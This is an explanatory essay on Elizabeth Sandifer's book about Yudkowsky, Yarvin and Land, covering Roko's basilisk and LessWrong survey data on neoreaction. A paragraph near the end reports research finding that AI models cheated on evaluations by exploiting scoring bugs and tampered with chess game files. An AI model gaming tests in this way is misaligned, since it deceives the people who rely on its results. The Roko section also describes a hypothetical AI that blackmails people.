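# Elizabeth Sandifer's "Neoreaction a Basilisk" and the dispute over rationalism's links to neoreaction

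## What is the book, and who are the three writers it reads together?

*Neoreaction a Basilisk: Essays on and Around the Alt-Right* is a collection of seven essays by the American writer Elizabeth Sandifer, who published it in full in December 2017. The long title essay studies three writers. Curtis Yarvin and Nick Land are the best-known neoreactionary writers, part of a movement of bloggers who reject democracy and equality. Eliezer Yudkowsky writes about reasoning errors and the dangers of artificial intelligence, and founded LessWrong, the main forum of the rationalist community. Many rationalists objected to Yudkowsky being grouped with Yarvin and Land. The dispute began before the book was published, and the journalist Klint Finley had already linked the two movements in "Geeks for Monarchy" (2013). Sandifer (2017) says outright that Yudkowsky does not belong to the alt-right, the loose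 far-right online movement that became widely known in 2016, but that he has "a variety of interesting links to the topic".

### From Kickstarter to book

Sandifer was then known mostly for a very long blog about *Doctor Who*. She wrote the title essay in late-night sessions and emailed it in instalments to her editor, David Gerard. Gerard (2016) announced the Kickstarter campaign on his blog on 1 May 2016, saying that he had spent six months editing the work and that the campaign had raised about $1,500 in its first twelve hours. Sandifer reported in *The Last Neoreaction a Basilisk Post You'll Have To Read For a While* that by the last day, a month later, it had raised more than $13,000 from 708 backers.

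The fundraising also expanded the book from a study of three writers into one about the alt-right at large. Sandifer promised extra essays as the total rose: one on Gamergate at $4,000, then one on Donald Trump, then at $8,000 the essay she discussed in *Why Jack and I Will Write About the Austrian School for Money*. Backers received the title essay that summer (Goodreads gives 24 June 2016 as the date of first publication), and the rest took another year and a half. Sandifer dated her introduction 26 November 2017, and Barnes & Noble lists the complete ebook from 10 December.

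Sandifer wrote the title essay before Trump's election and finished the book after it, which accounts for some of the unevenness in tone. She writes in the introduction that the project was fun when she started it, and that events then made it less fun and more important.

Of the other six essays, "The Blind All-Seeing Eye of Gamergate" is about the online harassment campaign that began in video gaming in 2014, and "Theses on a President" treats Trump as a pathological condition of New York City. Jack Graham, Sandifer's colleague at Eruditorum Press, co-wrote "No Law for the Lions and Many Laws for the Oxen is Liberty", on the Austrian School of free-market economics. "Lizard People, Dear Reader" is about the conspiracy theorist David Icke, and "My Vagina is Haunted" is about feminists who oppose the inclusion of transgender women. The last essay, "Zero to Zero", is about the investor Peter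 Thiel, who had financially backed both Yudkowsky and Yarvin. The dispute with the rationalists is almost entirely about the title essay, whose subjects Sandifer once summed up as "an AI crank, an extremist technolibertarian, and whatever the fuck Nick Land is".

### Eliezer Yudkowsky

People misjudge evidence in predictable ways. For instance, they look for facts that suit what they already believe, and they cling to a first guess after losing the grounds for it. Yudkowsky's essays, written first for Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias and then for LessWrong, teach readers to catch such errors in themselves and to change their minds as much as the evidence warrants, using probability theory as the standard. In an interview with Robinson (2022), *The Strange and Terrifying Ideas of Neoreactionaries*, Sandifer said that rationalists think themselves infallible, if not individually then at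 least as a group. But Yudkowsky's choice of the name LessWrong suggests the humbler aim of making fewer errors.

Yudkowsky most wants people to reason well about AI, which he thinks could kill everyone through indifference rather than hatred. If engineers built a system far more capable than any human and gave it a goal that left out human welfare, it would rearrange the world to suit that goal, and people would die because they were in the way or because it had another use for their atoms. On this view, the builders' good intentions offer little protection, because someone still has to work out how to specify a goal that stays safe when a system smarter than its makers pursues it. Yudkowsky's candidate was "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. He used the term "Friendly AI" for a superintelligent system that people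 could trust to pursue good ends.

In May 2022, half a year before the release of ChatGPT, Sandifer told Robinson that all this was rather good science fiction and had nothing to do with real AI research. She also pointed out that Yudkowsky has no qualifications in computer science.

### Curtis Yarvin

Yarvin is a software engineer from the San Francisco Bay Area who gained early readers by commenting on Overcoming Bias. From 2007 he wrote his own blog, *Unqualified Reservations*, under the pen name Mencius Moldbug.

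Yarvin starts from a premise few people would dispute, that every society treats some opinions as respectable and others as not, and that powerful institutions do much to draw the line. He singles out the universities, the press and the civil service, which he calls the Cathedral. In his account, professors, journalists and officials listen to one another and converge, so no committee has to direct them. He also claims that the consensus only ever moves left, and he pictured it as Cthulhu, the monstrous god of H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, always swimming leftwards.

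Yarvin gives up on elections because he thinks the Cathedral forms voters' opinions, which leaves them unable to correct it. He also holds that order is the highest political good, and that rebellion and unruliness are bad in themselves, whatever their cause. His remedy is a state that its owners run as a for-profit company, under a chief executive with the powers of an absolute monarch. A board of directors could dismiss the executive. Residents could not, but they could leave, and in a world of many small company-states, a ruler who governed badly would lose paying customers. Neoreactionaries call this exit, and it replaces voting as the residents' check on their rulers. It protects only those who can afford to leave and whom another state will admit.

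It is often hard to tell how seriously to take the details of Yarvin's proposals. He proposed that California secede with Steve Jobs, then head of Apple, as its king, and that Britain restore the Stuart dynasty, which lost the throne in 1688. Sandifer grants that he meant proposals like these partly as bait for readers. But she also says Yarvin wrote that Black people are genetically predisposed to make good slaves, and she told Robinson that she did not care whether he was being satirical.

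### Nick Land

Land is a British philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick until the late 1990s and later moved to Shanghai. At Warwick he was central to the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group that mixed French theory with science fiction and the occult. His writing from those years treats capitalism and computing as a single self-reinforcing process that keeps accelerating and that nobody controls. He is deeply pessimistic about human beings and doubts that they will stay in charge of anything for long. He nonetheless wants the process to go faster, a position known as accelerationism.

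Land's long essay "The Dark Enlightenment" (2012) gave neoreaction its other name. In it he explains Yarvin's blog to a new audience, calls the company-state "gov-corp", and sums up its constitution in the slogan "No Voice, Free Exit". Land's motive is a little different from Yarvin's desire for order. He sees the end of democracy as removing a brake on capital.

In an extract from the title essay, published as *A Teaser For An Upcoming Project*, Sandifer discusses Land's play on the word "cracker", a slur for poor white Southerners, and on the power of cracks to split things apart. She takes him to mean that racists are useful as a force of disintegration. She also notices that he seems glad to live far from them, since elsewhere in his essay he writes fondly of East Asian cities where anyone can walk safely at night. In her reading, he watches most neoreactionaries as if they were a culture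 in a petri dish.

Sandifer later described Land more bluntly, saying in the publicity for a 2022 book talk at NYU's Institute for Public Knowledge that he became a neo-Nazi. Land rejects the comparison with fascism. He defines fascism as a mass anti-capitalist movement, whereas he wants corporate power to organise society.

### Roko's basilisk

The book's title follows the pattern of William Blake's *Europe a Prophecy*, which has a huge snake on its title page, as Sandifer noted when she revealed the cover. The basilisk is a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, but Sandifer takes hers from LessWrong, where a user called Roko posted an argument in July 2010 that, if it were sound, would endanger anyone who read it. She uses this idea to interpret all three of her writers. The fullest account of the affair is the Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk*, a wiki article written by members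 of the LessWrong community, who had a stake in how the affair was portrayed.

Roko built on a puzzle in decision theory, the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get $10 each, and if both defect they get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting pays better whatever the other player does, so under the standard theory (causal decision theory) both players defect and get $1 each. But if someone plays against an exact copy of herself, both will make the same move, so her real choice is between $10 and $1, and she ought to cooperate. Yudkowsky had devised a "timeless" decision theory to produce that answer. It requires each player to know a great deal about how the other decides, but they don't have to communicate or even live at the same time.

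Roko replaced the bargain with a threat:

1. Suppose that people will one day build a superintelligent AI that carries out humanity's considered wishes. It would do so much good that an earlier start would be better, so it would have reason to want people in the past to hurry.
2. It cannot send anything back in time. But people alive now can try to predict what it will do, and if they predict well enough, its future policy affects their present choices.
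3. It might therefore commit itself to punishing those who knew what was at stake and did not help. Roko wrote of donors who gave less than "100% of their disposable incomes". In the usual telling the AI punishes people long dead by recreating them in a computer and torturing the copies.
4. A threat can move only someone who has thought of it. Punishing a person who never had the idea would gain the AI nothing, so ignorance is safe and reading the argument seems to be what puts the reader at risk.

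Sandifer calls this a reinvention of Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is so great. The stakes are similarly lopsided, but Roko's argument depends on predicting the AI's reasoning in detail, and most objections target that prediction. Pascal's argument does not require the believer to predict God's reasoning this way. Readers also often overlook that Roko wrote the post to argue against building an AI on Yudkowsky's plan, not to raise money for one.

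Yudkowsky replied in the thread, partly in capital letters, and called Roko an idiot. He then deleted the post and its discussion and banned the subject from LessWrong for about five years. Roko had mentioned that one person at Yudkowsky's institute was having nightmares about the idea, and Yudkowsky said he banned it partly to prevent more. He also said that only thinking about such a blackmailer in enough detail could give it a motive to carry out its threat.

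Although that sounds like belief, Yudkowsky said in 2014 that he had never thought Roko's version was correct. He had feared that somebody might find a variant that worked, and saw no benefit to anyone in spreading the idea. Nobody can verify what he was thinking, but his angry comment from 2010 largely supports his account. In it he already says that the right response is to ignore all such blackmail, and he doubts that anyone foolish enough to try knows enough to put themselves in danger. The comment also shows that he took the general class of ideas quite seriously, which is what his critics remember.

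He and others give several reasons why the threat fails. Once the AI exists, the past is fixed, and torturing people uses up resources for no benefit. That argument is not enough for someone who accepts timeless decision theory, which is designed to make agents keep such commitments. But the AI would do best if people believed the threat and it never carried it out, so a target has reason to fear the threat only if she can tell a real commitment from a bluff. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough about a future AI to do that. There is also no point in blackmailing an agent who is known never to give in, though the wiki article concedes that this last argument had no formal proof. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* quotes Yudkowsky putting the probability that a Friendly AI would torture people at about zero, and saying that he would build a different AI if he expected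 a design to behave that way.

The ban made the argument famous. Members of LessWrong could not explain on their own site what they thought of it, and for several years the main source was RationalWiki, a sceptics' wiki whose editors assumed that the community believed it. Sandifer told Robinson that David Gerard, who later edited her book, preserved the deleted thread there. In the same interview she described a panic across the whole community, but there is little evidence of one. Roko reported only one frightened person, most commenters rejected the argument at the time, and Gwern, a long-standing member, reported that only a few users seemed to take it very seriously. Yudkowsky has since called the deletion "a huge mistake".

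## What does the book argue, and how did its first readers answer?

Sandifer starts the title essay from the premise "let us assume that we are fucked". When she launched the full collection in 2017, she said it was about what the left can and should do when it faces defeats on an apocalyptic scale. Yudkowsky, Yarvin and Land also think the present order is heading for disaster, and each has his own system of ideas about what to do. Sandifer reads those systems as horror stories and looks for the basilisk in each.

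For Sandifer, a basilisk is a conclusion that follows from a writer's own premises and that the writer cannot bear to look at. The model is Roko's post, in which Roko built his threat almost entirely from Yudkowsky's ideas. In an excerpt on Eruditorum Press, Sandifer describes the technique as getting inside someone's thought and turning "their own methods and systems" against them, which she compares to hacking. She also borrows from the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who said he liked to give earlier philosophers a child that was recognisably theirs and also monstrous. In *Comics Reviews (April 20th, 2016)*, a post mostly about something else, she names another significant figure in the book, Eugene Thacker, an American theorist who treats horror fiction as a way of thinking about a world that human thought cannot reach.

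A hostile reader can push almost any system of ideas to an unpleasant conclusion, so this kind of reading works only if the conclusion actually follows from the writer's ideas and the writer avoids it. Sandifer's three cases don't meet these conditions equally well.

### Yudkowsky and the Predictor

Yudkowsky's basilisk is the literal one. Sandifer traces it to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle philosophers have argued over since 1969. A being that is extremely good at predicting people offers you two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the being predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. The being has already made its prediction, so taking both gets you $1,000 more whatever the opaque box holds. But people who take both get $1,000, while people who take only the opaque box get $1,000,000.

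Under Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, you should take one box, because your choice and the being's prediction are two runs of the same calculation and you should choose as if you were settling the result of both. Sandifer says that anyone who lives by this theory has to see herself both as the person deciding and as an outsider predicting the decision. She calls this "a self-imposed panopticon", after the prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching, and imagines the believer wondering what the Predictor thinks of her shoes and her job.

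In Sandifer's account, Yudkowsky takes the Predictor seriously because he hopes a future AI will run a perfect copy of him and let him live forever. He wants a way to bargain with that AI before it exists. Roko's threat depends on the same idea, since an AI that can bargain with people before it exists can also blackmail them.

That last step is a good one, and Roko did rely on Yudkowsky's decision theory. But Newcomb's problem doesn't need a perfect predictor, so Sandifer is too quick to think people could dismiss it by saying that perfect predictors are silly. Suppose the predictor is right with probability *p*, and you treat your choice as evidence of what it predicted. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000 × *p* on average, and taking both is worth $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − *p*). One box is worth more whenever *p* is above 0.5005, so a predictor slightly better than a coin toss is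 enough to raise the puzzle.

The claim that Yudkowsky could not face the conclusion is also doubtful. He deleted the thread, but said at the time that the right response to such blackmail was to ignore it. In a StoryGraph review of Sandifer's book, a reader called mesh_cos compared Roko to someone who suspects that an incantation will set off a nuclear explosion and posts it online for people to check. On that view, Yudkowsky was angry that Roko had been reckless, and had not found a secret flaw in his own ideas. According to mesh_cos, Sandifer quotes from the post in which Yudkowsky makes this point but leaves the point out.

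### Yarvin and Marx

Yarvin's basilisk is Karl Marx. In the first excerpt she published, Sandifer calls Yarvin "a failed Marxist in the sense that Jupiter is a failed star", meaning that he has much of the right material but not enough for it to ignite. (She later told Robinson that she had taken the phrase from Jack Graham.)

Like Yarvin, Marx asked where respectable opinions come from, and he answered that the class which owns the factories and the land also supplies the ruling ideas. A Marxist who read Yarvin on the Cathedral would ask who owns the newspapers and who pays for the universities, but Yarvin doesn't go that far. Sandifer pointed out to Robinson that finance appears nowhere on Yarvin's list of institutions that control opinion. Her example was Elon Musk, who was then buying Twitter and whose money let him take over a large part of public debate without help from professors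 or civil servants.

Yarvin begins where Marx began but ends up wanting a king. Sandifer thinks every one of his arguments has a Marxist counterpart that leads to the dictatorship of the proletariat, and that he never confronts these counterparts. She searched his blog, which runs to more than a million words, and found only 113 mentions of Marx, even counting "Marxism" as a term of abuse, compared with 469 of Hitler.

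The counts are striking but don't prove much by themselves. Anyone who argues for absolute rule has to keep discussing Hitler, because readers will keep bringing him up. Yarvin also traces progressive opinion to Protestant dissenters rather than to Marx, so he had a reason to write about people other than Marx. Sandifer allows that his silence about Marx could be contempt.

Sandifer has better evidence in "Technology, communism, and the Brown Scare", one of the last essays on the blog. Yarvin claims there that America is a communist country on every interpretation except an obviously idiotic one. He goes through several interpretations but never considers whether America is run on the principles of Karl Marx. None of the 113 mentions is in that essay. The omission is hard to explain by lack of space or relevance, and a later essay in boundary 2 agrees with Sandifer that Yarvin cannot take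 Marxism seriously as a living opponent.

Sandifer's complaint is that Yarvin never argues with a Marxist about whether he is right to leave money out. A defender of Yarvin could say that he is, because rich Americans mostly pick up their opinions from universities and newspapers, and that argument would be worth having.

Sandifer finds a second reversal in Yarvin's argument. He borrowed the "red pill" from the film *The Matrix*, where it lets the hero see that his world is an illusion, and he offers his blog as a cure for the Cathedral's brainwashing. In "How Dawkins Got Pwned" ("pwned" is gamers' slang for beaten or taken over), he starts from the biologist Richard Dawkins's idea that beliefs spread from mind to mind as genes do. He then asks what a perfectly designed parasitic belief would look like, to work out a general immunity to it. Sandifer says he is really using the technology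 of the red pill to build the Cathedral. She also mocks his premise that a healthy idea is true by definition and can't conflict with another healthy one, and suggests he think about chemotherapy, which poisons patients to cure them.

### Land and the right to leave

Land's explanation of the Cathedral in *The Dark Enlightenment* partly restores the role of money, since he asks whom capitalists pay for political favours and how much those favours are worth. Sandifer thinks this makes Yarvin look better than he is. She also points out that Land never quite endorses him. Land uses the first person only once in the essay, while Yarvin uses it constantly, and on his blog Land was sceptical about Yarvin's plans for a society after democracy. Sandifer calls Yarvin a utopian and Land a pessimist who finds Yarvin useful. She adds that nobody is sure whether Land is serious.

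In Sandifer's reading, Land is interested that Yarvin argues for monarchy from inside the libertarian tradition, which is supposed to be about individual freedom. Land opens with libertarians who had given up on elections. He quotes Peter Thiel's 2009 remark, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible", and then Michael Lind, a critic of libertarianism who had also concluded that it was incompatible with democracy.

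In rough outline, the book then argues from the libertarian view that freedom means not having others interfere with you. If voting doesn't protect you from interference, and usually produces more of it, your only remaining protection is to refuse and go elsewhere. Freedom shrinks to a right to say "no", and a state that lets its residents leave has given them all the freedom there is, however absolute its ruler. Sandifer calls this the right to pick whatever comes after "or you can" in a threat. On this reading, liberalism turns into neoreaction once liberals are honest about it, so liberals are secretly neoreactionaries, rather than Yarvin being secretly a liberal.

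This is a good argument against some libertarians. It is weaker against liberalism, because most liberals have also considered equality before the law and a say in who governs them essential. Someone who never thought freedom was only non-interference need not follow the argument past its first step.

Land exercised the right to leave when he moved to Shanghai, but nobody can leave reality. He calls reality "Gnon", a name he made by rearranging the initials of "Nature or Nature's God", and defines it as "no less than reality, whatever else is believed". The word was useful because atheist programmers and Christian traditionalists could both accept it without settling whether God exists. Sandifer also sees something bleaker in it. Gnon is how the world is, whether or not anyone consents, and nobody can negotiate with it, so if freedom is only the ability to leave, nobody can be free from Gnon.

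She connects this, delicately, to a mental breakdown that Land has written about, at the end of his academic career. His philosophy had always been about the violent destruction of the self. In her account, he found the end he had been looking for but declined it. One commenter under the excerpt doubted this, saying Land still seems to want capital to consume humanity. Land is an awkward case for Sandifer's method because he appears to enjoy looking at things other people can't.

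### Ligotti, Blake, Fanon and Miéville

Sandifer answers the three by bringing in writers who take similarly bleak ideas further, rather than by defending democracy. One is the American horror writer Thomas Ligotti, who argues in *The Conspiracy Against the Human Race* that consciousness is a terrible mistake and that people would be better off not existing. His view is much bleaker than Land's. In a Goodreads review, Kit Power found that Ligotti's pessimism threatened to overwhelm Land and everything else in the essay.

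Sandifer told Robinson that Yarvin despises William Blake and the whole tradition of English radicals, many of whom she regards as role models. She spends a long passage on Satan as "the first Whig", Samuel Johnson's old joke about rebels, and reads Milton's *Paradise Lost* alongside Blake's invented mythology. Blake's Urizen, a tyrant who shuts the world up inside laws of his own reasoning, suits a book about men who build systems. The British fantasy novelist China Miéville, a Marxist who loves Lovecraft's sort of monster, shows that a writer can take up such monsters without turning reactionary.

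Frantz Fanon, a psychiatrist from Martinique, has the most definite role. He wrote in *Black Skin, White Masks* that a Black man under colonial rule has one self among Black people and another that he performs for white people. Sandifer brings him in after a passage on white nationalists, whose great terror, she says, is invasion by outsiders. She thinks this terror is their weak point, and wants her readers to imagine being invaded and living with the result, a divided self. She asks whether anyone could have such a self without the oppression that produced Fanon's, and whether it could even be desirable. She answers yes, and says the best example so far is Yudkowsky with his Predictor.

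It is strange to compare timeless decision theory, which nobody forced on Yudkowsky, with the second self that colonial rule forced on Fanon. Sandifer admits that the idea of a second self grew out of real suffering but thinks she can adapt it. Her case rests partly on the claim that no other culture has ever taken over Europe's, and commenters on the excerpt quickly cited the Moors, the Mongols and the Ottomans. The passage still matters to the dispute because Sandifer draws part of her answer from Yudkowsky as well as criticizing him.

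That answer seems to be empathy. Predicting how someone else will respond is central to Sandifer's idea of a divided self, and it is close to imagining what it is like to be them. Artur Nowrot wrote on Goodreads that the second half of the essay stresses the radical potential of empathy. Another reviewer there took Sandifer to mean that Yudkowsky, Yarvin and Land all fear infection by people unlike themselves, and that those who can let others in will prove more resilient, though perhaps not resilient enough. On StoryGraph, a reader called nickjagged asked why not become monstrous, if fascists can't look at these monsters without flinching. These readers liked the book, but several admitted they got lost. The reviewer who wrote about infection was not fully sure what Sandifer had found, and Power said that the end "plain got away from me".

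### Does the book call Yudkowsky a neoreactionary?

Complaints about grouping Yudkowsky with neoreactionaries reached Sandifer within days of the Kickstarter's launch, and Yudkowsky himself had raised the worry earlier. She replied in *Neoreaction, Rationalism, and Eliezer Yudkowsky* (May 2016) that "Eliezer Yudkowsky is not a neoreactionary." She said he had explicitly rejected the philosophy and was hostile to its worst beliefs. She apologised for anything she had written that suggested otherwise and offered to edit it. She said she had included him because she needed someone who wasn't evil, and called him "one of the good guys".

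Sandifer also said that she had not written the book to prove a link between the two movements. She listed several ties between them, but thought it self-evident that a writer could move from one subject to the other. The excerpts mostly support her account. In one she says that the "fundamental connection" among her three writers is a taste for cyberpunk, the science fiction of hackers and computer networks, which is a claim about style rather than politics. A passage that Robinson read to her from the end of the book calls several alt-right figures stupid by name, but does not include Yudkowsky among them.

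Her other defence is weaker. She said that the book also discusses Fanon and Miéville, and that it no more makes Yudkowsky a neoreactionary than it makes Yarvin a socialist. But she uses Fanon and Miéville to support her argument, while Yudkowsky is one of three people she introduces as her "main characters", and the other two are the best-known neoreactionaries alive. The title joins the name of their movement to an incident on his website, and she conceded in the same post that she was "insinuating something" by it. The first excerpt also contrasts neoreaction "proper" with "the broader Rationalist movement", which a reader could easily take to mean that neoreaction is part of rationalism.

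The blogger nydwracu, who moved in both circles and had done the most to spread the complaint, replied under her post. Sandifer had called him a white nationalist, and he answered "lol". He said the book's contents would hardly matter, because even "if it had nothing in it but pictures of Teletubbies" it would feed a false story about Yudkowsky.

He had a point, because some early readers did come away believing what Sandifer said she had not meant, and she could have foreseen it. In July 2016 a backer who reviewed the book on Dreamwidth described it as organised around the rationalists, the neoreactionaries and the alt-right, "and the ways in which they intersect". On Goodreads one reader that August called its subjects "three alt-right thinkers", and another in October called them neoreactionaries. These readers had the 2016 version, which came out before Sandifer wrote the introduction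 that sets Yudkowsky apart from the alt-right. Other readers got the distinction right, and a few online reviews can't show how common the mistake was.

### The first rationalist reviews

Sandifer offered review copies to rationalists and neoreactionaries who wanted to attack the book, and collected the results in *Basilisk a Reaction*. Sandifer, who had a fundraiser to promote, reported that Yudkowsky told everyone to stop talking about the book, which he referred to only as "[CENSORED]". She thought he was repeating the mistake he had made with Roko. He could also have been joking about his own reputation, or he may not have wanted to advertise a book that makes fun of him.

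Other rationalists ignored his advice and responded at length, with remarkably good humor given that Sandifer had called their movement a cult. The Tumblr user nostalgebraist wrote a long series of posts that reached a mixed verdict, and Sandifer fixed a few passages in her draft because of it. She called psybersecurity's three-part response a "good bad review", meaning that its author had tried to understand the book and had sensible reasons for disliking it. One part, "Pwning Sandifer", applied her own method to her and called Ligotti "nothing more than pure unadulterated evil". A third reader, socialjusticemunchkin, imitated her style in a review of about ten parts and deliberately left out Part 9, because Yarvin had never finished Part 9c of one of his own series.

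Sandifer's account became harsher over the years. In May 2016 she wrote that Roko's basilisk "didn't actually freak out a huge number of people" and that Yudkowsky did not believe in it. The publisher's blurb was already less careful, saying Yudkowsky had "freaked out". By 2022 she was telling Robinson that everyone in the community had suffered "a complete emotional meltdown". She cited no new evidence, and her earlier version fits the record better.

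Sandifer has been more consistent in calling Yudkowsky a crackpot, largely because she considers his fears about AI science fiction. That was easier to say in 2016, or even in 2022. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an independent evaluator, reported that leading models had cheated on some of its tests, for instance by exploiting bugs in the scoring code. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, published the same year, Palisade Research told models to beat a strong chess program, and some tampered with the game's files instead of playing fairly. This is a long way from human extinction, but it is an example of what Yudkowsky worried about, AI systems pursuing a goal by means their makers never intended. It counts against the word "crackpot", though it has no bearing on whether his readers had anything to do with neoreaction.

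## How much did the two movements overlap?

Klint Finley said very little about the rationalists in "Geeks for Monarchy", which TechCrunch published on 22 November 2013. He wrote that readers might have seen neoreactionaries on LessWrong or Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, "having cryptic conversations" about Moldbug and the Cathedral. He also mentioned that a neoreactionary blogger, Michael Anissimov, had been media director of MIRI, Yudkowsky's research institute. Most of the article summarized neoreactionary beliefs, which Finley thought shed some light on the culture of the technology industry.

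Finley thought neoreaction appealed to white male "geeks" because, in its account, they were the world's natural rulers and a secret religious order was oppressing them. Reporters were then writing often about sexism in technology companies and gentrification around San Francisco. People who took this coverage as persecution could find an explanation in neoreaction, and if they acted on it they attracted more coverage. But Finley said he wasn't suggesting a conspiracy, that he didn't necessarily think Peter Thiel was a neoreactionary, and that the movement was an extreme minority which would probably never get beyond "a tiny cult following". His main source for criticism of the movement was Scott Alexander, whose Anti-Reactionary FAQ he quoted without mentioning that Alexander was one of the most popular writers on LessWrong.

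In the blog post *Ready For Prime Time?*, Pollack, a neoreactionary sympathiser, agreed with another blogger that Finley had reduced a varied community to "a gaggle of monarchists".

Yudkowsky answered in a note that he added to an old LessWrong thread, where a user had asked why Moldbug was so popular on the site. The thread had reached the first page of Google's results for Moldbug's name. Yudkowsky wrote that Moldbug was not popular there, since only 30 of the 1,195 respondents to the site's 2012 survey (2.5%) had called themselves reactionary or "Moldbuggian". He accused Finley of describing an alternate reality in which LessWrong admired Moldbug for speaking up for resentful Silicon Valley elites. Finley had said only that neoreactionaries turned up on LessWrong, which is consistent with the survey.

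### What the 2.5% can show

The figure needs a small correction because Yudkowsky combined answers to two questions. Thirty people chose "reactionary" in one question about their politics, and 19 gave "Moldbuggian" in another. The total is between 30 and 49 (4.1%), depending on how many people gave both answers.

Later surveys produced similar numbers. In 2013, 40 of 1,636 respondents (2.4%) called themselves reactionary. *2014 Survey Results* lists 29 neoreactionaries among 1,503 respondents (1.9%). The closest comparable figure for 2016 comes from a table of charitable donations by political affiliation in *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis*, which lists 28 neoreactionaries among about 1,515 people (1.8%). The questions changed from year to year, so the slight fall may not reflect a real change.

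These numbers show that LessWrong was not a neoreactionary site, since progressives outnumbered reactionaries 14 to one in 2012. But the 30 reactionaries slightly outnumbered the people who chose "conservative" in the same question, which would be strange almost anywhere else.

Yudkowsky's 2.5% is the share of LessWrong respondents who were neoreactionaries. But someone who worries that LessWrong fed the movement would want to know the share of neoreactionaries who came through LessWrong, which depends on how many neoreactionaries there were altogether. Nobody counted them, though Alexander later put the movement at "a few hundred" people. If there were 300, the 30 in the survey would be a tenth of the movement, even though hardly anyone on the site agreed with them.

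A LessWrong user made the same point with invented numbers. Suppose 5 of a society's 10 neoreactionaries and 500 of its 10,000 liberals read LessWrong. Neoreactionaries would then be about 1% of the readers, but half of all neoreactionaries would read the site, and they would naturally think of it as one of theirs. A similar effect may explain why another user first came across LessWrong on a map of neoreactionary websites.

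The estimate of a tenth could be badly wrong in either direction. The survey in 2012 found 30 neoreactionaries on the site, but its organiser suspected that it had reached only a small part of the community. If it missed half of the site's neoreactionaries, there were 60, or a fifth of the estimated 300 overall. But Yarvin said in late 2013 that his blog had received 500,000 views, and counting his regular admirers as well as the committed bloggers might raise the total to 3,000. The survey's 30 would then be 1%. Respondents also chose whether to take part, and some were joking, including one who said he was willing to be a fascist if he could be the leader.

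Even a perfect count wouldn't show whether people joined LessWrong before or after they became neoreactionaries, and only those who joined before could have come to neoreaction through it. Yudkowsky thought it had mostly gone the other way, with Yarvin bringing some of his own readers to Overcoming Bias, where they stayed when LessWrong split off from it. That is plausible, but the survey totals can't confirm it.

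There is also no good baseline for the 2.5%. If 300 neoreactionaries had all lived in the United States, they would have been about one American in a million, and 2.5% is more than 25,000 times that. But the general population is a poor comparison, because nine in ten respondents in 2012 were men, their average age was 28, and the most common profession was practical computing. A fair comparison would be with other places where young male programmers argued about politics, such as Hacker News or the libertarian blogs, but there are no matching figures for those.

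The surveys also contain a better reason for suspicion, which Yudkowsky didn't discuss. People can like some of a movement's ideas without taking its name. Finley said neoreactionaries were obsessed with "human biodiversity", which he described as a new label for scientific racism, and especially with the belief that intelligence is mainly genetic. In the *2014 Survey Results*, 1,321 people rated their agreement with human biodiversity from 1 to 5. The average was 2.93, and at least a quarter of them gave it a 4 or a 5. In the same survey, immigration averaged 4 and feminism 3.67. So LessWrong's users were liberal on most questions but divided on this one. Some may have understood the phrase more innocently than Finley did, but the result suggests that a neoreactionary could find people on LessWrong willing to consider at least one of the movement's central beliefs.

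### Shared people, money and arguments

Yarvin's comments on Overcoming Bias are the oldest tie between the two movements. They show that he and Yudkowsky shared an audience, but they are poor evidence that Yarvin got his politics there. Finley wrote that Yarvin started out as a commenter on a different site, 2blowhards. RationalWiki's *Neoreactionary movement*, which is hostile to both camps, adds that Yarvin's founding text, "A formalist manifesto", first appeared on 2blowhards as a guest post in April 2007. Yarvin's description of his own journey doesn't mention Yudkowsky. He described it as "from Mises to Carlyle", meaning from the free-market economist Ludwig von Mises to the Victorian historian Thomas Carlyle, by way of Hans-Hermann Hoppe, a libertarian critic of democracy.

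Yarvin showed signs of the same taste much earlier. For his 2014 Baffler article, *Mouthbreathing Machiavellis Dream of a Silicon Reich*, Corey Pein found a message that Yarvin had posted as a student in 1991. In it, Yarvin wondered whether the vicious infighting of Soviet bureaucrats brought "stronger men to the top" than American politics did.

Sandifer suspects a closer relationship. In her 2016 post on Eruditorum Press, she said Yarvin had written about Yudkowsky and rejected him "with the ardor only an ex-believer can muster". She is guessing from his tone, and people are often just as heated about a rival they never followed. One LessWrong commenter remembered the two as enemies almost since they started blogging.

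Anissimov is a much stronger link, because he belonged to both groups. After he worked for MIRI, he and some friends set up More Right, a neoreactionary blog whose name is an obvious pun on LessWrong. He was also a significant figure in neoreaction. *Neoreactionary movement* reproduces his list of its six core beliefs, of which the first is a rejection of equality "in all its forms" and the last is that democracy should be abolished.

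Anissimov's case also involves shared ideas. According to RationalWiki, he argued that ordinary people were too selfish to be trusted with the most powerful future technologies, which might wipe out humanity if everyone had them, and that a new aristocracy should therefore control them. MIRI's staff would have recognised the fear of extinction, but the aristocracy was his own addition. Someone with the same fear could just as well conclude that nobody should build the technology, or that elected governments should regulate it. One former employee used a concern he shared with MIRI to argue for neoreaction, but his example doesn't show that MIRI was sympathetic. Yudkowsky publicly repudiated neoreaction, and RationalWiki, which rarely gives him the benefit of the doubt, accepts that he wanted nothing to do with it.

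Peter Thiel's money also connects the two groups. He backed MIRI and invested in Tlon, the software company Yarvin co-founded. The Baffler reported that Yarvin's co-founder, John Burnham, had accepted $100,000 from Thiel at 18 to skip college and start a business. Burnham first planned to mine asteroids but ended up working with Yarvin on networking software.

Shared funding by itself proves little about shared beliefs. A donor can support two people who disagree, and Thiel supported many unusual projects, including the Seasteading Institute, which hoped to build libertarian communities at sea. The money would matter more if it had changed what Yudkowsky or Yarvin wrote, or if Thiel had picked them both for their politics, but neither Finley nor Pein offered evidence of either. Pein did argue that Thiel sounded like Yarvin, quoting a 2012 lecture in which Thiel told Stanford students that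 a startup "is basically structured as a monarchy". But Pein conceded that Thiel had never publicly endorsed Yarvin's political writing, and any resemblance between Thiel and Yarvin doesn't involve Yudkowsky.

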